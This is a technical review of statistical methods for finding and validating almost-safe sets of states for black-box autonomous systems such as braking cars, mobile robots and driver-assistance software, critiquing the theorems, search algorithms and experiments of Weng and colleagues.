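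Wang and Jungers therefore use a practical substitute. They count a run as permanent once it has stayed in X for a long time and its newest state is close to an earlier one. A deterministic system that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself forever, but one that returns only to a nearby state may be drifting slowly towards the edge of X. It is also hard to guess how long the run needs to be. In one of their examples, the set hardly changed after 20 steps, but across 1,000 repetitions of the test, the last observed exit ranged from step 25 to step 76.

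The result is also awkward to use, because the only way to check whether a new starting state belongs to the chosen O_k is to run the system for k steps. Wang and Jungers add a second phase that approximates the set from the nearest tested points and bounds how much of the region the approximation misclassifies. That bound doesn't make the approximation itself almost invariant, because many states could lead into the small part it misclassifies.

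### Cells and their centres

Weng and colleagues instead describe the set using cells that together cover it. Each cell contains the states that differ from its centre by at most δ in every dimension. A computer can check whether a state belongs to the set by measuring the state's distance from the centres, without a formula for the set's shape. In the letter, δ can differ between dimensions, because metres and metres per second are not comparable.

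The braking car's rectangle divides into 250 cells with half-widths of 2 metres and 1 m/s. Without disturbances, the tester could run the car once from each centre and would need no statistics. This soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. The letter's two-robot case study has six dimensions, and a complete grid at its finest resolution would have 250,000 cells. With disturbances, one run from each centre isn't enough, because another run from the same centre may end differently.

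The final definition therefore combines cells with a tolerance. Write Φ for the set, Φ_δ for the region that its cells cover, and σ for a randomly drawn centre. The set is εδ-almost safe if Φ_δ contains no failure states and

P(f(σ; ω) ∉ Φ_δ) ≤ ε.

This probability is calculated over the set's own centres, so a small set can't have a low exit probability just because the space around it is large, as it can under Wang and Jungers's definition. The requirement that the whole of Φ_δ be free of failures comes from *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (Weng, Zhu and Redmill, 2022). The letter requires only that the set itself be free of failures, although a cell near the edge can overlap the failure set even when its centre is safe.

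In the letter, Weng and colleagues state the inequality "for all" disturbances, which sampling cannot establish. Suppose one run in a million meets a gust that throws the system out of the set from any start. The exit probability for that gust is 1, so the set fails the definition as written, but it will almost certainly pass a test of a few thousand runs. The runs can only bound the probability of exit over the random centre and the random disturbance jointly.

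### The validation theorem

The driver-assistance paper states the theorem most clearly. The tester takes a set whose cells contain no failure states, draws N starting states independently from the cell centres, and runs the system from each. If every state of every run lies inside the cells and N is at least ln β / ln(1 − ε), the set is εδ-almost safe with confidence at least 1 − β. This is the zero-failure bound applied to exits from the set instead of crashes, so 99% confidence at ε = 0.001 again takes 4,603 runs. The bound assumes that the tester fixed the set before making these runs, and does not necessarily hold for a set chosen using their results.

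The condition printed in the letter is weaker, requiring only that no run reach a failure state, and it doesn't imply the theorem's conclusion. For example, the maker falsely claims that the braking car is safe from 30 metres at any speed up to 20 m/s. If each run lasts one second, the shortest length the theorem allows with one-second steps, the car is still 12.5 metres from the obstacle when the run ends, even from the worst start. No run reaches a failure state, so the domain meets the printed condition however many runs the tester makes. Under the condition in the driver-assistance paper, the tester would reject the domain almost at once, because 11% of the starts leave it within that second.

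The omission looks like a slip in the theorem's statement rather than a flaw in the procedure. The letter's search method adds states to the set whenever a run leaves it. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), a later paper by the same group on legged robots, the search likewise stops only after N consecutive runs have been safe and stayed inside the covered set. But a tester who applied the letter's theorem exactly as printed could certify a domain from which the car crashes.

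### Whether the guarantee is Bayesian

In the letter, Weng and colleagues call failure-rate estimation "frequentist" and associate the almost-safe set with the "Bayesian" view of probability, reasoning that ε implies a prior probability and that sampling yields the posterior.

The theorem uses the same frequentist reasoning that gives the zero-failure bound on a failure rate. Its proof treats the exit probability as a fixed unknown number and ε as a limit chosen by the tester. If the exit probability exceeds ε, the probability of a clean record is at most (1 − ε)^N. A Bayesian analysis would start with a probability distribution over the possible exit probabilities and update it with the results. The proof contains no such distribution, so the theorem doesn't support a Bayesian interpretation.

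A Bayesian analysis of the same runs starts from a prior over the exit probability. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, then after N runs without an exit the probability that the true value exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(N+1). For 4,603 runs and ε = 0.001 this is again about 1%, so with this prior the two approaches nearly agree. Other priors give different answers. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidate sets have an exit probability just above 0.001 and the remaining one has an exit probability of zero. About 1% of the bad sets get through 4,603 runs without an exit, so roughly one bad set passes for every good one.

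### How long the system stays inside

The letter's abstract describes a domain in which the system would remain "safe indefinitely with high probability", and the text states that the property obtained from finite runs generalizes to infinite ones. This would be correct if the invariance were exact, because a system that can't leave the domain in one step can never leave it, but it doesn't follow for any tolerance above zero.

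Suppose that the system has a probability of 0.001 of leaving the set at each step, independently of what happened before. The probability that it leaves within 100 steps is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The robots in the letter's case study move in steps of 0.1 seconds, so 100 steps take ten seconds. After 693 steps, or 69 seconds, the system has a 50% chance of having left the set, and after an hour it has almost certainly left. To keep the exit probability over an hour at 0.001, the tester would have to bound the one-step probability at about 1 in 36 million, which requires around 166 million runs without an exit.

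Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because the definition limits the probability of leaving the set only for states drawn from the tester's starting distribution, and the distribution is different after one step. Imagine a robot on a floor of 1,000 tiles, one of which is at the top of a staircase. The robot moves to that tile from any other tile, and from there it falls. If the tester picks the first tile at random, the probability of a fall in the first step is 0.001, so the floor meets the definition, but the robot is certain to fall within two steps.

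For the same reason, run length matters more than Weng and colleagues suggest in the companion paper, where they call it irrelevant in theory as long as the run contains at least one step after the start. They are right for the one-step definition. But if all 4,603 runs last 100 steps and stay inside, the same calculation bounds the probability of leaving at any time during those 100 steps at 0.001. On the tiled floor, the first two-step run would reveal the problem, which single-step runs would usually miss. Longer runs take more computing, and they still provide no information about what happens after they end.

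Wu, Xue and colleagues guarantee only that a certain fraction of the states in their set can stay inside at the next step. They explain that reliable predictions for black-box systems often extend only one or a few steps ahead. They still suggest reapplying the guarantee whenever the system is inside the set, to monitor it for longer. If the same fraction is supposed to hold each time, the tiled floor is a counterexample. Their fraction refers to states drawn uniformly, and they note that states in operation aren't distributed this way.

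Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study what safety for all time would require in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They consider systems with continuous dynamics and independent random disturbances from a bounded range, any part of which can occur. They prove that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains an exactly robust invariant set. The set is necessary because, without it, some sequence of disturbances leads out of the region from every state. If the probability of such a sequence within the next M steps is at least some positive p from every state, the system survives j periods of M steps with probability at most (1 − p)^j, which falls to zero as j grows.

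Wu, Ong and Xue first compute a robust invariant set and then use samples to show that the system probably reaches it safely within a limited time. For the braking car, the invariant set consists of the stopped states, and four seconds are enough to reach it. But they compute the invariant set from the system's equations, which a black-box tester doesn't have. A black-box tester could use the same argument only with outside knowledge, for instance that a parked car stays parked.

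### What a tested centre shows about its cell

The theorem covers starts at the centres of cells, but the real system will almost never start exactly at one. For example, one of the braking car's cells has its centre at 19 m/s and 38 metres from the obstacle. At that speed the car needs 36.1 metres to stop, which leaves 1.9 metres to spare. But the cell extends to 20 m/s and 36 metres, where the car needs 40 metres and hits the obstacle. About a quarter of the cell is unsafe.

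This can happen even with a perfect test result. The car stops in time from the centres of 217 of the rectangle's 250 cells. Runs from all 217 centres stay inside the region these cells cover until the car stops, so the set meets the definition with ε = 0. Yet 0.8% of the region's area consists of starts that end in a collision, and more runs from the same centres would never reveal them.

Comparing the excluded area with the failure rate wouldn't reveal the error either. The 217 cells leave out 13.2% of the rectangle, almost exactly the true failure rate of 13.3%, because the unsafe corners they include have nearly the same area as the safe corners they leave out.

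Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving every half-width multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. At any finite cell size, a safe centre proves nothing about nearby states unless the tester knows how much the next state can change when the starting state changes. A Lipschitz constant L bounds this change, so that two states a distance r apart lead to states at most L·r apart. For the braking car at 5 m/s or more, a start within 2 metres and 1 m/s of a centre leads to a state within 3 metres and 1 m/s of the centre's next state. If the centre's next state is at least that far inside the set, every start in the cell stays in the set for that step.

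*Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) obtains provably invariant sets for unknown systems in this way, but it requires a bound on the Lipschitz constant as an input. A black-box tester can't get such a bound from the runs, and some systems have none. For example, software that brakes only when an obstacle is closer than a fixed threshold treats two almost identical states on either side of that threshold quite differently. Weng and colleagues' method can handle systems without a Lipschitz constant, which they count as an advantage, but for those systems the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the centres.

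If the set is already fixed, the tester can make the bound apply to the whole area by drawing starts from anywhere in the cells instead of only from their centres. About 37 of 4,603 starts drawn uniformly from the braking car's 217 cells would end in a collision.

A cell whose centre fails can also contain safe points. At 15 m/s and 22 metres, the centre of one cell, the braking car needs another half metre to stop in time, so the centre fails. But a car at 14 m/s and 24 metres, in the same cell, stops with more than 4 metres to spare. The companion paper shows that a search that discards every cell whose centre fails can throw away part of the true safe set.

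## Algorithms that search for the safe set

The validation theorem applies to a set that the tester already has. If a run leaves that set, the tester knows that the claim is false, but not which part of the set is still safe. Identifying that part is a matter for quantification. Weng and colleagues distinguish an easier form of quantification, finding any safe set, from a harder one, finding the largest. If a safe set exists, there is a largest one, because the union of safe sets is also safe. A system that starts in one of those sets never leaves it, and so never leaves the union.

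The terms for judging a search come from motion planning, where programs look for a robot's path by random sampling. A search is probabilistically complete if its probability of finding a safe set tends to one as the number of runs grows, and asymptotically optimal if the same is true of the largest safe set.

### Simpler searches and their flaws

The most obvious search draws candidate sets at random and validates each one until one passes. If each independent draw has probability c of giving a safe set, n draws include a safe one with probability 1 − (1 − c)^n, which tends to one as n grows if c is above zero. Weng and colleagues call this search incomplete because c stays the same however many runs the tester makes, but this shows only that failed draws don't improve later ones. The search is incomplete only if c is zero, though in practice a very small c is just as bad. Suppose a tester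 builds candidates for the braking car by tossing a coin for each of the 250 cells. A safe candidate has to leave out all 33 cells whose centres lead to a collision, which happens on average once in 8.6 billion attempts.

A more sensible search starts with all the cells and deletes a cell whenever a run from its centre leaves the remaining region. It learns from failures, but it never restores a cell or changes the cell size. For example, it deletes the cell centred at 22 metres and 15 m/s after one run, although about 41% of that cell's area is safe. The mistake can spread, because a later run that passes through the safe part of a deleted cell counts as leaving the region, and the search then deletes the cell where that run began. The search is therefore incomplete in the full sense, because if the only safe region lies off-centre inside a single cell, the search deletes that cell at the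 first test and further runs can't restore it.

The opposite approach grows the set outward from one random start. The program runs the system, makes every newly visited state the centre of a new cell, and draws the next start from the centres collected so far. If a run fails, the program discards everything and begins again from a new random start. After enough consecutive runs add nothing, it shrinks the cells, which opens gaps for later runs to fill.

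Weng and colleagues prove that this search is probabilistically complete if it begins inside a safe set. The set can only grow, and it must eventually stop growing because a bounded region holds only finitely many cells of a given size. After that, the search is ordinary validation of a fixed set.

But the search finds only the states it can reach from its starting state. If the braking car starts at 21 metres and 10 m/s, it passes through (13.5, 5) and stops at (11, 0). Every further run repeats these three states, so the search ends with three cells. This result is correct but almost useless, because the cells cover 1% of the rectangle when nearly 87% of it is safe. Starting from many points removes this weakness, and the search becomes asymptotically optimal with enough starts and small enough cells. Weng and colleagues consider their own combination of deletion and growth more efficient.

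### Pruning and exploring together

The combined method is called Synchronous Pruning and Exploration. When a run leaves the current region without failing, simple deletion removes the starting state, whereas the combined method keeps it and adds the newly visited state. The combined method deletes a state only after a failure.

The letter places this search inside an outer loop that gradually tightens the tolerance ε, the resolution δ and the error probability β. With the counter as the group's later papers define it, the procedure is as follows:

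1. Choose generous initial values of ε, δ and β. Cover everything outside the failure set with cells, and store their centres as the points of a graph that has no connections yet. Set a counter to zero.
2. Draw a centre at random from the current set and run the system from it.
3. If the run reaches a failure, delete its start and every state that the graph connects to it, record them as unsafe, and set the counter back to zero.
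4. If the run leaves the covered region without failing, add the new state as the centre of a cell, connect it to the start in the graph, and set the counter back to zero.
5. If the run stays inside, add one to the counter. Go back to step 2 until the counter reaches ln β / ln(1 − ε).
6. Multiply ε, δ and β by fixed factors below one, cover the surviving region with the smaller cells, reset the counter and return to step 2.
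7. Stop when all three values are small enough for the purpose.

Reducing δ gradually saves a great deal of work, because the search never needs small cells for a region that it rules out early. In the letter's study of two robots, four cells cover the whole state space at the start, compared with 250,000 at the final resolution.

Smaller cells also let the search recover safe states that it deleted earlier. After the tester halves the braking car's cells, one of the new centres lies at 39 metres and 19.5 m/s. One second later the car is at 22 metres and 14.5 m/s. This state is in the safe part of the deleted cell, and the search adds it to the set.

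The search can use the graph to remove several states after one failure. If state A led to state B in an earlier run, and a run from B now crashes, then A can also end in a crash, and the search deletes it without another test. Weng and colleagues describe the states to delete as those that connect to the start of the failed run "directly or indirectly", without specifying the direction. The direction doesn't matter for a system without disturbances, because every state that follows an unsafe start leads to the same crash. With disturbances, following the connections forwards can delete safe states. For example, the car whose deceleration varies between 4 and 5 m/s² may start 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It stops 5 metres short if it brakes at 5 m/s² throughout, and crashes if it brakes at 4. If a good run adds the stopped state to the graph and a later run from the same start crashes,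 a search that follows the connections forwards deletes the stopped state, even though it is safe. Following the connections only backwards avoids this.

Another gap in the companion paper's printed algorithm is that it doesn't reset the counter when a run enters a state close to a known unsafe state but doesn't crash. The algorithm reasonably leaves such states out of the set, so a run that has left the set can count towards the proof that runs stay inside it. The versions for driver-assistance systems and legged robots avoid this by counting only runs that stay in the set.

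Those later versions also keep a list of states from failed runs, called a replay buffer. After a crash, the next runs start from the stored centres nearest to these states, because dangerous states tend to lie together. These starts are not independent random draws, so they can't support the statistical bound. The program therefore counts runs only when the list is empty. (In the printed code, the run that uses up the last entry may already count. One additional run fixes this.) The companion paper suggests saving old runs and replaying them after shrinking the cells. A tester can use these replays to change the set but not to confirm it, because the old runs helped to choose the set and so are not independent of it.

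### What asymptotic optimality leaves open

Write S* for the largest safe set. Asymptotic optimality means

P(the search returns S*) → 1 as the number of runs N → ∞.

Weng and colleagues sketch a proof in three steps. First, for fixed ε, δ and β, the set eventually stops changing. Second, this final set is the largest one, because otherwise the search would still delete an unsafe state or add a safe one. Third, shrinking all three values removes the remaining error.

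The companion paper adds the condition that the initial cells must be small enough for at least one to fit inside each separate safe region. Otherwise the search could delete an isolated region at the start and never enter it again. The formula meant to ensure this requires each region to have a volume of at least (δ/2)^n, where n is the number of dimensions. But a cell has a volume of (2δ)^n, which is 16 times as much in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in six, so a region can satisfy the formula and still be far too small to contain a cell. A long, thin region may have no room for one whatever its volume. The idea behind the condition is sound, but a tester can't check it without knowing the smallest safe region, which is part of what the search is meant to find.

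Even where the theorem holds, it gives no rate of convergence. A tester can't use it to determine whether 5,000 runs or 5 billion are enough to come within 1% of the largest set, or whether the current set is too large or too small. Only the validation theorem covers a finite number of runs, and it limits exits from the set but not the set's size. The three cells that the outward search finds for the braking car would pass any validation, as would a set that contains only parked cars.

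With unlimited runs, the search approaches the robustly safe region, which may be too small to be useful. For a car whose brakes fail extremely rarely, that region contains only states in which the car is already stopped. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 returns a more useful set for this car because it stops before finding every possible failure.

In the driver-assistance paper, Weng and colleagues keep ε and δ fixed so that the number of runs is practical for a test programme. They concede that the search then loses its completeness guarantee, but add that a tester can approach the guarantee again by choosing very small values, which may dramatically increase the testing required.

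### Testing only near the edge

If a system can move only a short distance in one time step, a tester can check whether a set is invariant by testing only the states near its edge. Suppose that no component of the state changes by more than s̄ per step. A state in the set that lies further than s̄ from the edge is still inside after one step, whatever the controller and the disturbances do. The set is therefore invariant if and only if every state in it within s̄ of the edge leads to a state in the set.

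In each time step of 0.1 seconds, the braking car moves at most 2 metres and slows by 0.5 m/s. A tester who knows only these two limits has to examine a strip about 2 + v/10 metres wide above the curve d = v²/10. This strip makes up roughly 3.5% of the safe region. With one-second steps, the car can move 17.5 metres and slow by 5 m/s per step, and the strip grows to 31% of the region.

The reduction also lowers the number of runs needed. If 96.5% of the starts cannot leave in one step, the exit rate of the whole set is 3.5% of the exit rate in the strip. To bound the whole set's exit rate at 0.001 with 99% confidence, the tester only has to bound the strip's exit rate at about 0.029, which takes about 160 runs instead of 4,603.

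This calculation shows that the two exit rates differ. The companion paper wrongly states that a set meets the tolerance ε if and only if its strip does. A set can meet a tolerance of 0.001 while nearly 3% of the starts in its strip leave. The paper's formula also requires the next state to stay within the strip, so a robot that moves from the edge into the safe interior would count as leaving. The letter correctly states the theorem for exact invariance and requires only that the system stay in the whole set.

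The tester must get the bound s̄ from a source other than the tests, but this takes less knowledge than finding the Lipschitz constant needed to extend a result from a cell's centre to the rest of the cell. For example, a tester who knows a vehicle's top speed and the length of a time step can calculate how far the vehicle could travel in that step. In the letter's study, two robots that each move at up to 1 m/s along an axis can change their relative position by 0.2 metres in a tenth of a second, and Weng and colleagues set s̄ to 0.5, which leaves a margin. The reduction fails for states that can jump, such as when an object suddenly appears in front of a car.

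### The growth in the number of cells

Covering a region of volume V in n dimensions takes at least V/(2δ)^n cells of half-width δ. With ten cells along each dimension, a grid has a hundred cells in two dimensions, a million in six and 10^20 in twenty. Adding a third robot to the letter's study would add four dimensions (two for position and two for velocity) and raise the full grid from 250,000 cells to 2.5 billion.

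Skipping the interior helps less as the number of dimensions rises, because a larger share of the region lies near an edge. In a grid with ten cells along each dimension, the outermost layer contains 36% of the cells in two dimensions, 74% in six and 99% in twenty.

Weng and colleagues say the computation in their search grows on the order of N², or N log N if the tester examines only states near the edge. Neither paper derives these figures, and N depends on the number of states in the graph, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Part of the computation goes into checking whether a run stays in the set. A simple program compares each visited state with every centre, so with 250,000 centres, a run of 100 steps can take 25 million comparisons. Weng and colleagues point out that computing safe sets from a model has the same difficulty with many dimensions. For large problems,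 they advise accepting a coarser δ and a larger ε.

The final count, 2,302 runs for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, the search took less than half of all the runs with a simulated walking robot, and the final count took the rest. But a fixed number of runs covers a smaller share of the cells as the number of cells rises. In a set of 250,000 cells, 2,302 runs can start from fewer than 1% of the centres. The system could leave the set every time it started from any of 250 centres, and the set would still meet the tolerance of 0.001. A large set in many dimensions can therefore have a respectable guarantee even though nearly all of its cells have never been tested as starting points.

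### When the search may stop

The search stops after N consecutive runs that neither add nor remove a state. Weng and colleagues observe that every such search ends with a validation, and all four papers apply the validation theorem to the final set as if it were the only one the tester had examined. But each change to the set creates a new candidate with its own chance of passing by luck.

The search accepts the first candidate that passes. A candidate whose exit rate exceeds ε passes with probability at most β, but the chance of accepting one grows as the search tests more of them. With β = 0.1 and ten candidates whose exit rates are just above ε, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

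The braking car shows how this could happen. Suppose a sensor fault makes it crash in 0.2% of runs from each of the 217 centres that are otherwise safe. Then no set of these centres meets a tolerance of 0.001, so a correct search should return no set. After each crash, the search deletes one cell and restarts the counter. Each candidate has a probability of 0.998^2302, or about 1%, of completing 2,302 runs without a crash, but the search can try up to 217 candidates. The probability that it accepts one of them is 89%, although β is supposed to limit this to 10%.

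A set that exceeds the tolerance has a realistic chance of passing only if its exit rate is close to the tolerance, which limits the damage. A set with an exit rate of 1%, ten times the tolerance, passes all 2,302 runs about once in 11 billion attempts. A search that stops too early will therefore usually return a set that exceeds the tolerance by only a small factor. The stated confidence is still wrong, and a regulator who relies on it should know that.

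The tester can correct the error by giving each candidate a smaller share of β. Let the k-th candidate have the error probability

β_k = β / (k(k + 1)).

The set that becomes the k-th candidate depends on earlier runs, but the runs that count towards its acceptance are new. If its exit rate exceeds ε, it therefore passes with probability at most β_k, whatever happened before. The probability that the search ever accepts a bad candidate is at most the sum of these shares. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms cancel:

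Σ β_k = β · [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = β.

The bound holds for any number of candidates, and the tester doesn't have to know the number in advance. Every restart of the counter must count as a new candidate, even if the set happens to be the same as before. The k-th candidate then needs

N_k ≥ ln(β / (k(k + 1))) / ln(1 − ε)

consecutive runs without a change. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 this gives:

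| Candidate | Permitted error | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05 | 2,995 |
| 2nd | 0.017 | 4,093 |
| 10th | 0.00091 | 7,000 |
| 100th | 0.0000099 | 11,518 |

With these numbers, the probability that the search accepts a set for the car with the faulty sensor falls from 89% to about 0.3%. It will almost always delete all 217 cells after roughly 108,000 runs and correctly report that it found no safe set.

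A tester who fixes a maximum number of candidates can also split β evenly among them. With at most 100 candidates, each gets an error probability of 0.001, and the required number of runs rises from 2,302 to 6,905. This takes fewer runs than the other scheme from the tenth candidate onwards, but the tester must stop without a result if the hundredth candidate fails. Under either scheme, only the accepted candidate needs the full number of runs, since testing of the others stops at their first exit or failure.

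The letter's algorithm lowers β only after a round ends with an accepted set. This doesn't solve the problem, because all the candidates within a round share the same β. Halving β at every restart would keep the total error within the limit, but the hundredth candidate would then need about 71,600 runs.

Researchers who design controllers for uncertain systems had dealt with the same problem years earlier. Their programs propose a controller, test it on randomly drawn conditions, and correct it if it fails. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) describes a strategy, credited to earlier work, that increases the number of test conditions very slightly with each new proposal, so that the guarantee holds for whichever controller the program accepts. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013)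 bounds the probability of returning a bad solution by treating a stop at each iteration as a separate case. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (2013) uses the same general scheme. The safe-set papers could have adopted such a rule with little extra work.

The correction makes it harder for good sets to pass. A set with an exit rate of 0.0005, half the tolerance, completes 2,302 runs without an exit 32% of the time, but 6,905 runs only 3% of the time. If a run does exit, the search changes a set that was already good enough, and if the exit was a rare crash, it deletes a start that met the tolerance. Alamo and colleagues noticed a similar problem in controller design, where a strict rule can miss an existing solution, so they let a candidate pass with a limited number of violations. Doing the same for safe sets would mean using the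 exact upper limit for k failures instead of the zero-failure formula.

A tester can also separate the search from the final test. The search can then use any stopping rule, reuse old runs and concentrate on dangerous states. When it ends, the tester fixes the set and makes 2,302 new runs from independently drawn centres. Because this test examines only one set, its error probability is at most 0.1, however many candidates the search tried. If some runs leave the set, the tester can still report an upper limit on the exit rate. If the tester then returns to the search and tests a revised set, the two tests have to split the allowed error probability β.

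## Experiments on vehicles and robots

In the letter, Weng and colleagues tried their search on two mobile robots that have to avoid each other. Theory predicts a safe region for the robots' controller, so the researchers could compare the region they measured with the predicted one. All the searches described here, on these robots and later on cars and walking machines, ran in simulators.

### Two robots that avoid each other

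The robots' controller uses a control barrier function, which is a number h that it calculates from the state. The designer chooses h so that it is zero or positive as long as the robots still have room to avoid each other, and negative otherwise. At every moment, the controller allows only accelerations for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means that h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. Robots that start with h ≥ 0 therefore keep h ≥ 0, which makes that region forward invariant. Among the accelerations that remain, the controller picks the one closest to what the robot's planner wanted.

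This argument assumes that the controller corrects the robot continuously, but in the study it chose an acceleration and held it for 0.1 seconds. Such a delay can make a car brake too late. Suppose the braking car's software decides when to brake, the spare distance is h = d − v²/10, and h may fall by at most α(h) = 20h metres per second. At 41 metres from the obstacle and 20 m/s, h is 1 metre and may fall by 20 metres per second, so the controller lets the car cruise. A tenth of a second later, the car is 39 metres from the obstacle and needs 40 to stop. With continuous correction, it would have started to brake during that tenth of a second.

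The state of the two robots has six variables, made up of their relative position (two coordinates, each within ±10 metres) and the velocity of each robot (two components each, up to 1 m/s). A collision occurs when their centres are within a metre of each other. The tested robot heads for a randomly drawn target. Under the first test policy, the other robot does the same. Under the second, it predicts the tested robot's path between 0.2 and 5 seconds ahead and tries to intercept it, but still obeys the barrier condition. Each run lasts at most 10 seconds. The final cells have half-widths of 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s, and the search uses ε = 0.001 at 90% confidence.

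The measured safe region was smaller than the theoretical one. The two boundaries coincided where the robots were moving apart, but robots heading towards each other needed more distance than the theory predicts. Weng and colleagues attribute the extra distance to the controller's time steps. They also mention the planner, which the theory leaves out, as a possible cause of discrepancies. Repeating the search with a shorter time step would help separate the two causes.

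The safe sets shrank as the tolerance became stricter. The intercepting robot gave a smaller set than the ordinary robot at the same tolerance, although the two sets were about the same size at ε = 0.001.

### From volume to failure rate

Weng and colleagues also used the size of the safe set to estimate how often the robots collide. If S* is the largest safe set, S the whole state space and C the failure set, their formula is

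failure rate = 1 − |S*| / |S \ C|,

where the bars denote volume. For the braking car, this gives the correct 13.3%.

The formula holds only under two conditions, which the letter does not state. The starts must be uniformly distributed over the states outside the failure set, because the formula gives every part of that space the same weight. The starting state must also determine the outcome. Suppose the braking car decelerates at 5 m/s² in half of the runs and at 4 m/s² in the other half. Only starts with d ≥ v²/8 are safe in every run, and the other starts make up 16.7% of the rectangle. But a car that starts between the curves d = v²/10 and d = v²/8 crashes only half the time, so the failure rate is 15%.

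The two robots don't meet the second condition. The tested robot's target is random and isn't one of the six state variables, so the same starting state can lead to a collision in one run and not in another. In principle, the volume should overstate the collision rate. The effect may be small, because robots that are already too close to stop will collide wherever the target is.

The formula gave a collision rate of 0.01078 with the intercepting robot, from searches that took 5,250 runs on average. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling gave 0.01089 from 50,000 runs. Weng and colleagues conclude that their method reached nearly the same answer with about a tenth of the runs.

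The two estimates agree more closely than their precision supports. The Monte Carlo estimate has a 95% margin of about ±0.0009, or a range of 0.0100 to 0.0118, so a volume estimate 8% away would also have agreed with it. The volume estimate is uncertain too, because even if the safe set meets its tolerance, one start in a thousand may still lead out of it to a collision, which would raise the rate by up to 0.001. The guarantee does not limit the opposite error, in which the search deletes safe states.

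The tenfold saving is also doubtful. The figure of 0.01078 comes from the average size of the safe set, apparently over 20 searches, which would make about 105,000 runs in total. A tester who runs one search of 5,250 runs gets only one set. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would give a margin of about ±0.0028, or 26% of the rate. A fair comparison would set this margin against the spread of the 20 individual estimates and use the same test policy for both methods. Weng and colleagues don't state which policy the Monte Carlo runs used.

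The 5,250 runs can start from only about 2% of the 250,000 cells in a complete grid. They also pass through other cells, but the search never started a run from most of the volume it counts as safe. This is reasonable if the dangerous states lie close together, as they do for two robots about to collide. A small unsafe region elsewhere would hardly change the volume, and the search could easily miss it.

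*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) considers volume coverage one of the weaker measures of how well one set approximates another. The Hausdorff distance is stricter because it is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Two sets can have nearly equal volumes but different shapes, as the braking car's 217 cells and its true safe region do.

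Weng and colleagues report that most versions of their search also needed fewer runs than importance sampling. They didn't count the runs that importance sampling used to find its test distribution, and this omission favours importance sampling. The comparison with the Monte Carlo estimate shows that the volume method wasn't badly wrong for these robots, but not that it can measure failure rates with fewer runs in general.

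### Cars in a line

In the companion paper, Weng and colleagues tested a car that follows another in the same lane. The state consists of the two speeds and the gap between the cars. The lead car can brake at up to 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². They compared two rules for the following car, one of which brakes at 10 m/s² until the car stops. The other is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead, with braking limited to 4.67 m/s².

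With ε = 0.001 and 90% confidence, the safe set for constant braking was 35% larger than the one for the IDM. For constant braking, having the lead car always brake as hard as it could produced the same safe set with a fifth of the runs. This shortcut works because the lead car's most dangerous action is obvious, which isn't true in busier traffic.

The volumes are those of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the set. If the true safe set has a dent, the hull also includes the unsafe states in that dent.

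Weng and colleagues then tested a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent combines a decision module, a route planner and a controller that follows the route. Its past waypoints and tracking errors affect how it drives but aren't part of the three-variable state, so they count as disturbances. Speeds ranged up to 16 m/s and gaps from 5.5 to 60 metres, and the lead car braked as hard as it could. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 90% confidence, the final count takes 230 runs.

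They say this test covers various weather conditions, but their results compare an aggressive version of the agent with a cautious one and aren't broken down by weather. The cautious agent's safe set contained the aggressive agent's, so within the accuracy of the test, the cautious agent was safe wherever the aggressive one was. The searches took 1,070 seconds of simulation time for the aggressive agent and 1,720 for the cautious one.

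A third study put the tested car between a lead car and a follower. The state has five variables (three speeds and two gaps), with speeds up to 6 m/s and gaps from 5 to 25 metres. The tolerance was again 0.001 at 90% confidence. The lead car behaved as before, but the follower always braked, at between 3 and 7 m/s². Weng and colleagues didn't let it accelerate because the other two cars could then trap the tested car from any starting state, leaving no safe set to find.

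Constant braking at 10 m/s² gave a safe set 9% larger than the IDM's with respect to the car in front, but 15% smaller with respect to the car behind. A car that brakes harder is less likely to hit the car ahead and more likely to be hit from behind. Weng and colleagues add the volumes of the two sets for each rule, which gives the IDM a slightly larger total, but they caution that a larger set doesn't necessarily make a car safer overall. Overall safety depends on which states the car encounters in use and how much each kind of collision matters.

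### Driver-assistance systems

For the driver-assistance paper, Weng and colleagues tested four simulated decision systems behind a lead car that always braked at 5 m/s². Gaps were up to 100 metres, speeds up to 30 m/s, and runs up to 30 seconds long. Three of the systems were versions of the IDM with different brakes. The fourth combined adaptive cruise control with an emergency-braking module taken from a 2011 Volvo V60. They also tested Openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, under different conditions.

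The researchers repeated each search with different random seeds, ten times for the decision systems and five times for Openpilot. The table gives averages at 99.9% confidence. Overlap is the volume common to all the sets from the repeated searches, divided by the volume that at least one of them covers.

| System | Tolerance ε | Runs | Runs with a collision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control with emergency braking | 0.01 | 1,913 | 185 | 1.000 |
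| IDM, brakes up to 3 m/s² | 0.01 | 1,893 | 161 | 1.000 |
| IDM, brakes up to 5 m/s² | 0.01 | 1,629 | 75 | 0.998 |
| IDM, brakes up to 7 m/s² | 0.01 | 1,376 | 49 | 1.000 |
| Openpilot | 0.1 | 704 | 142 | 0.897 |

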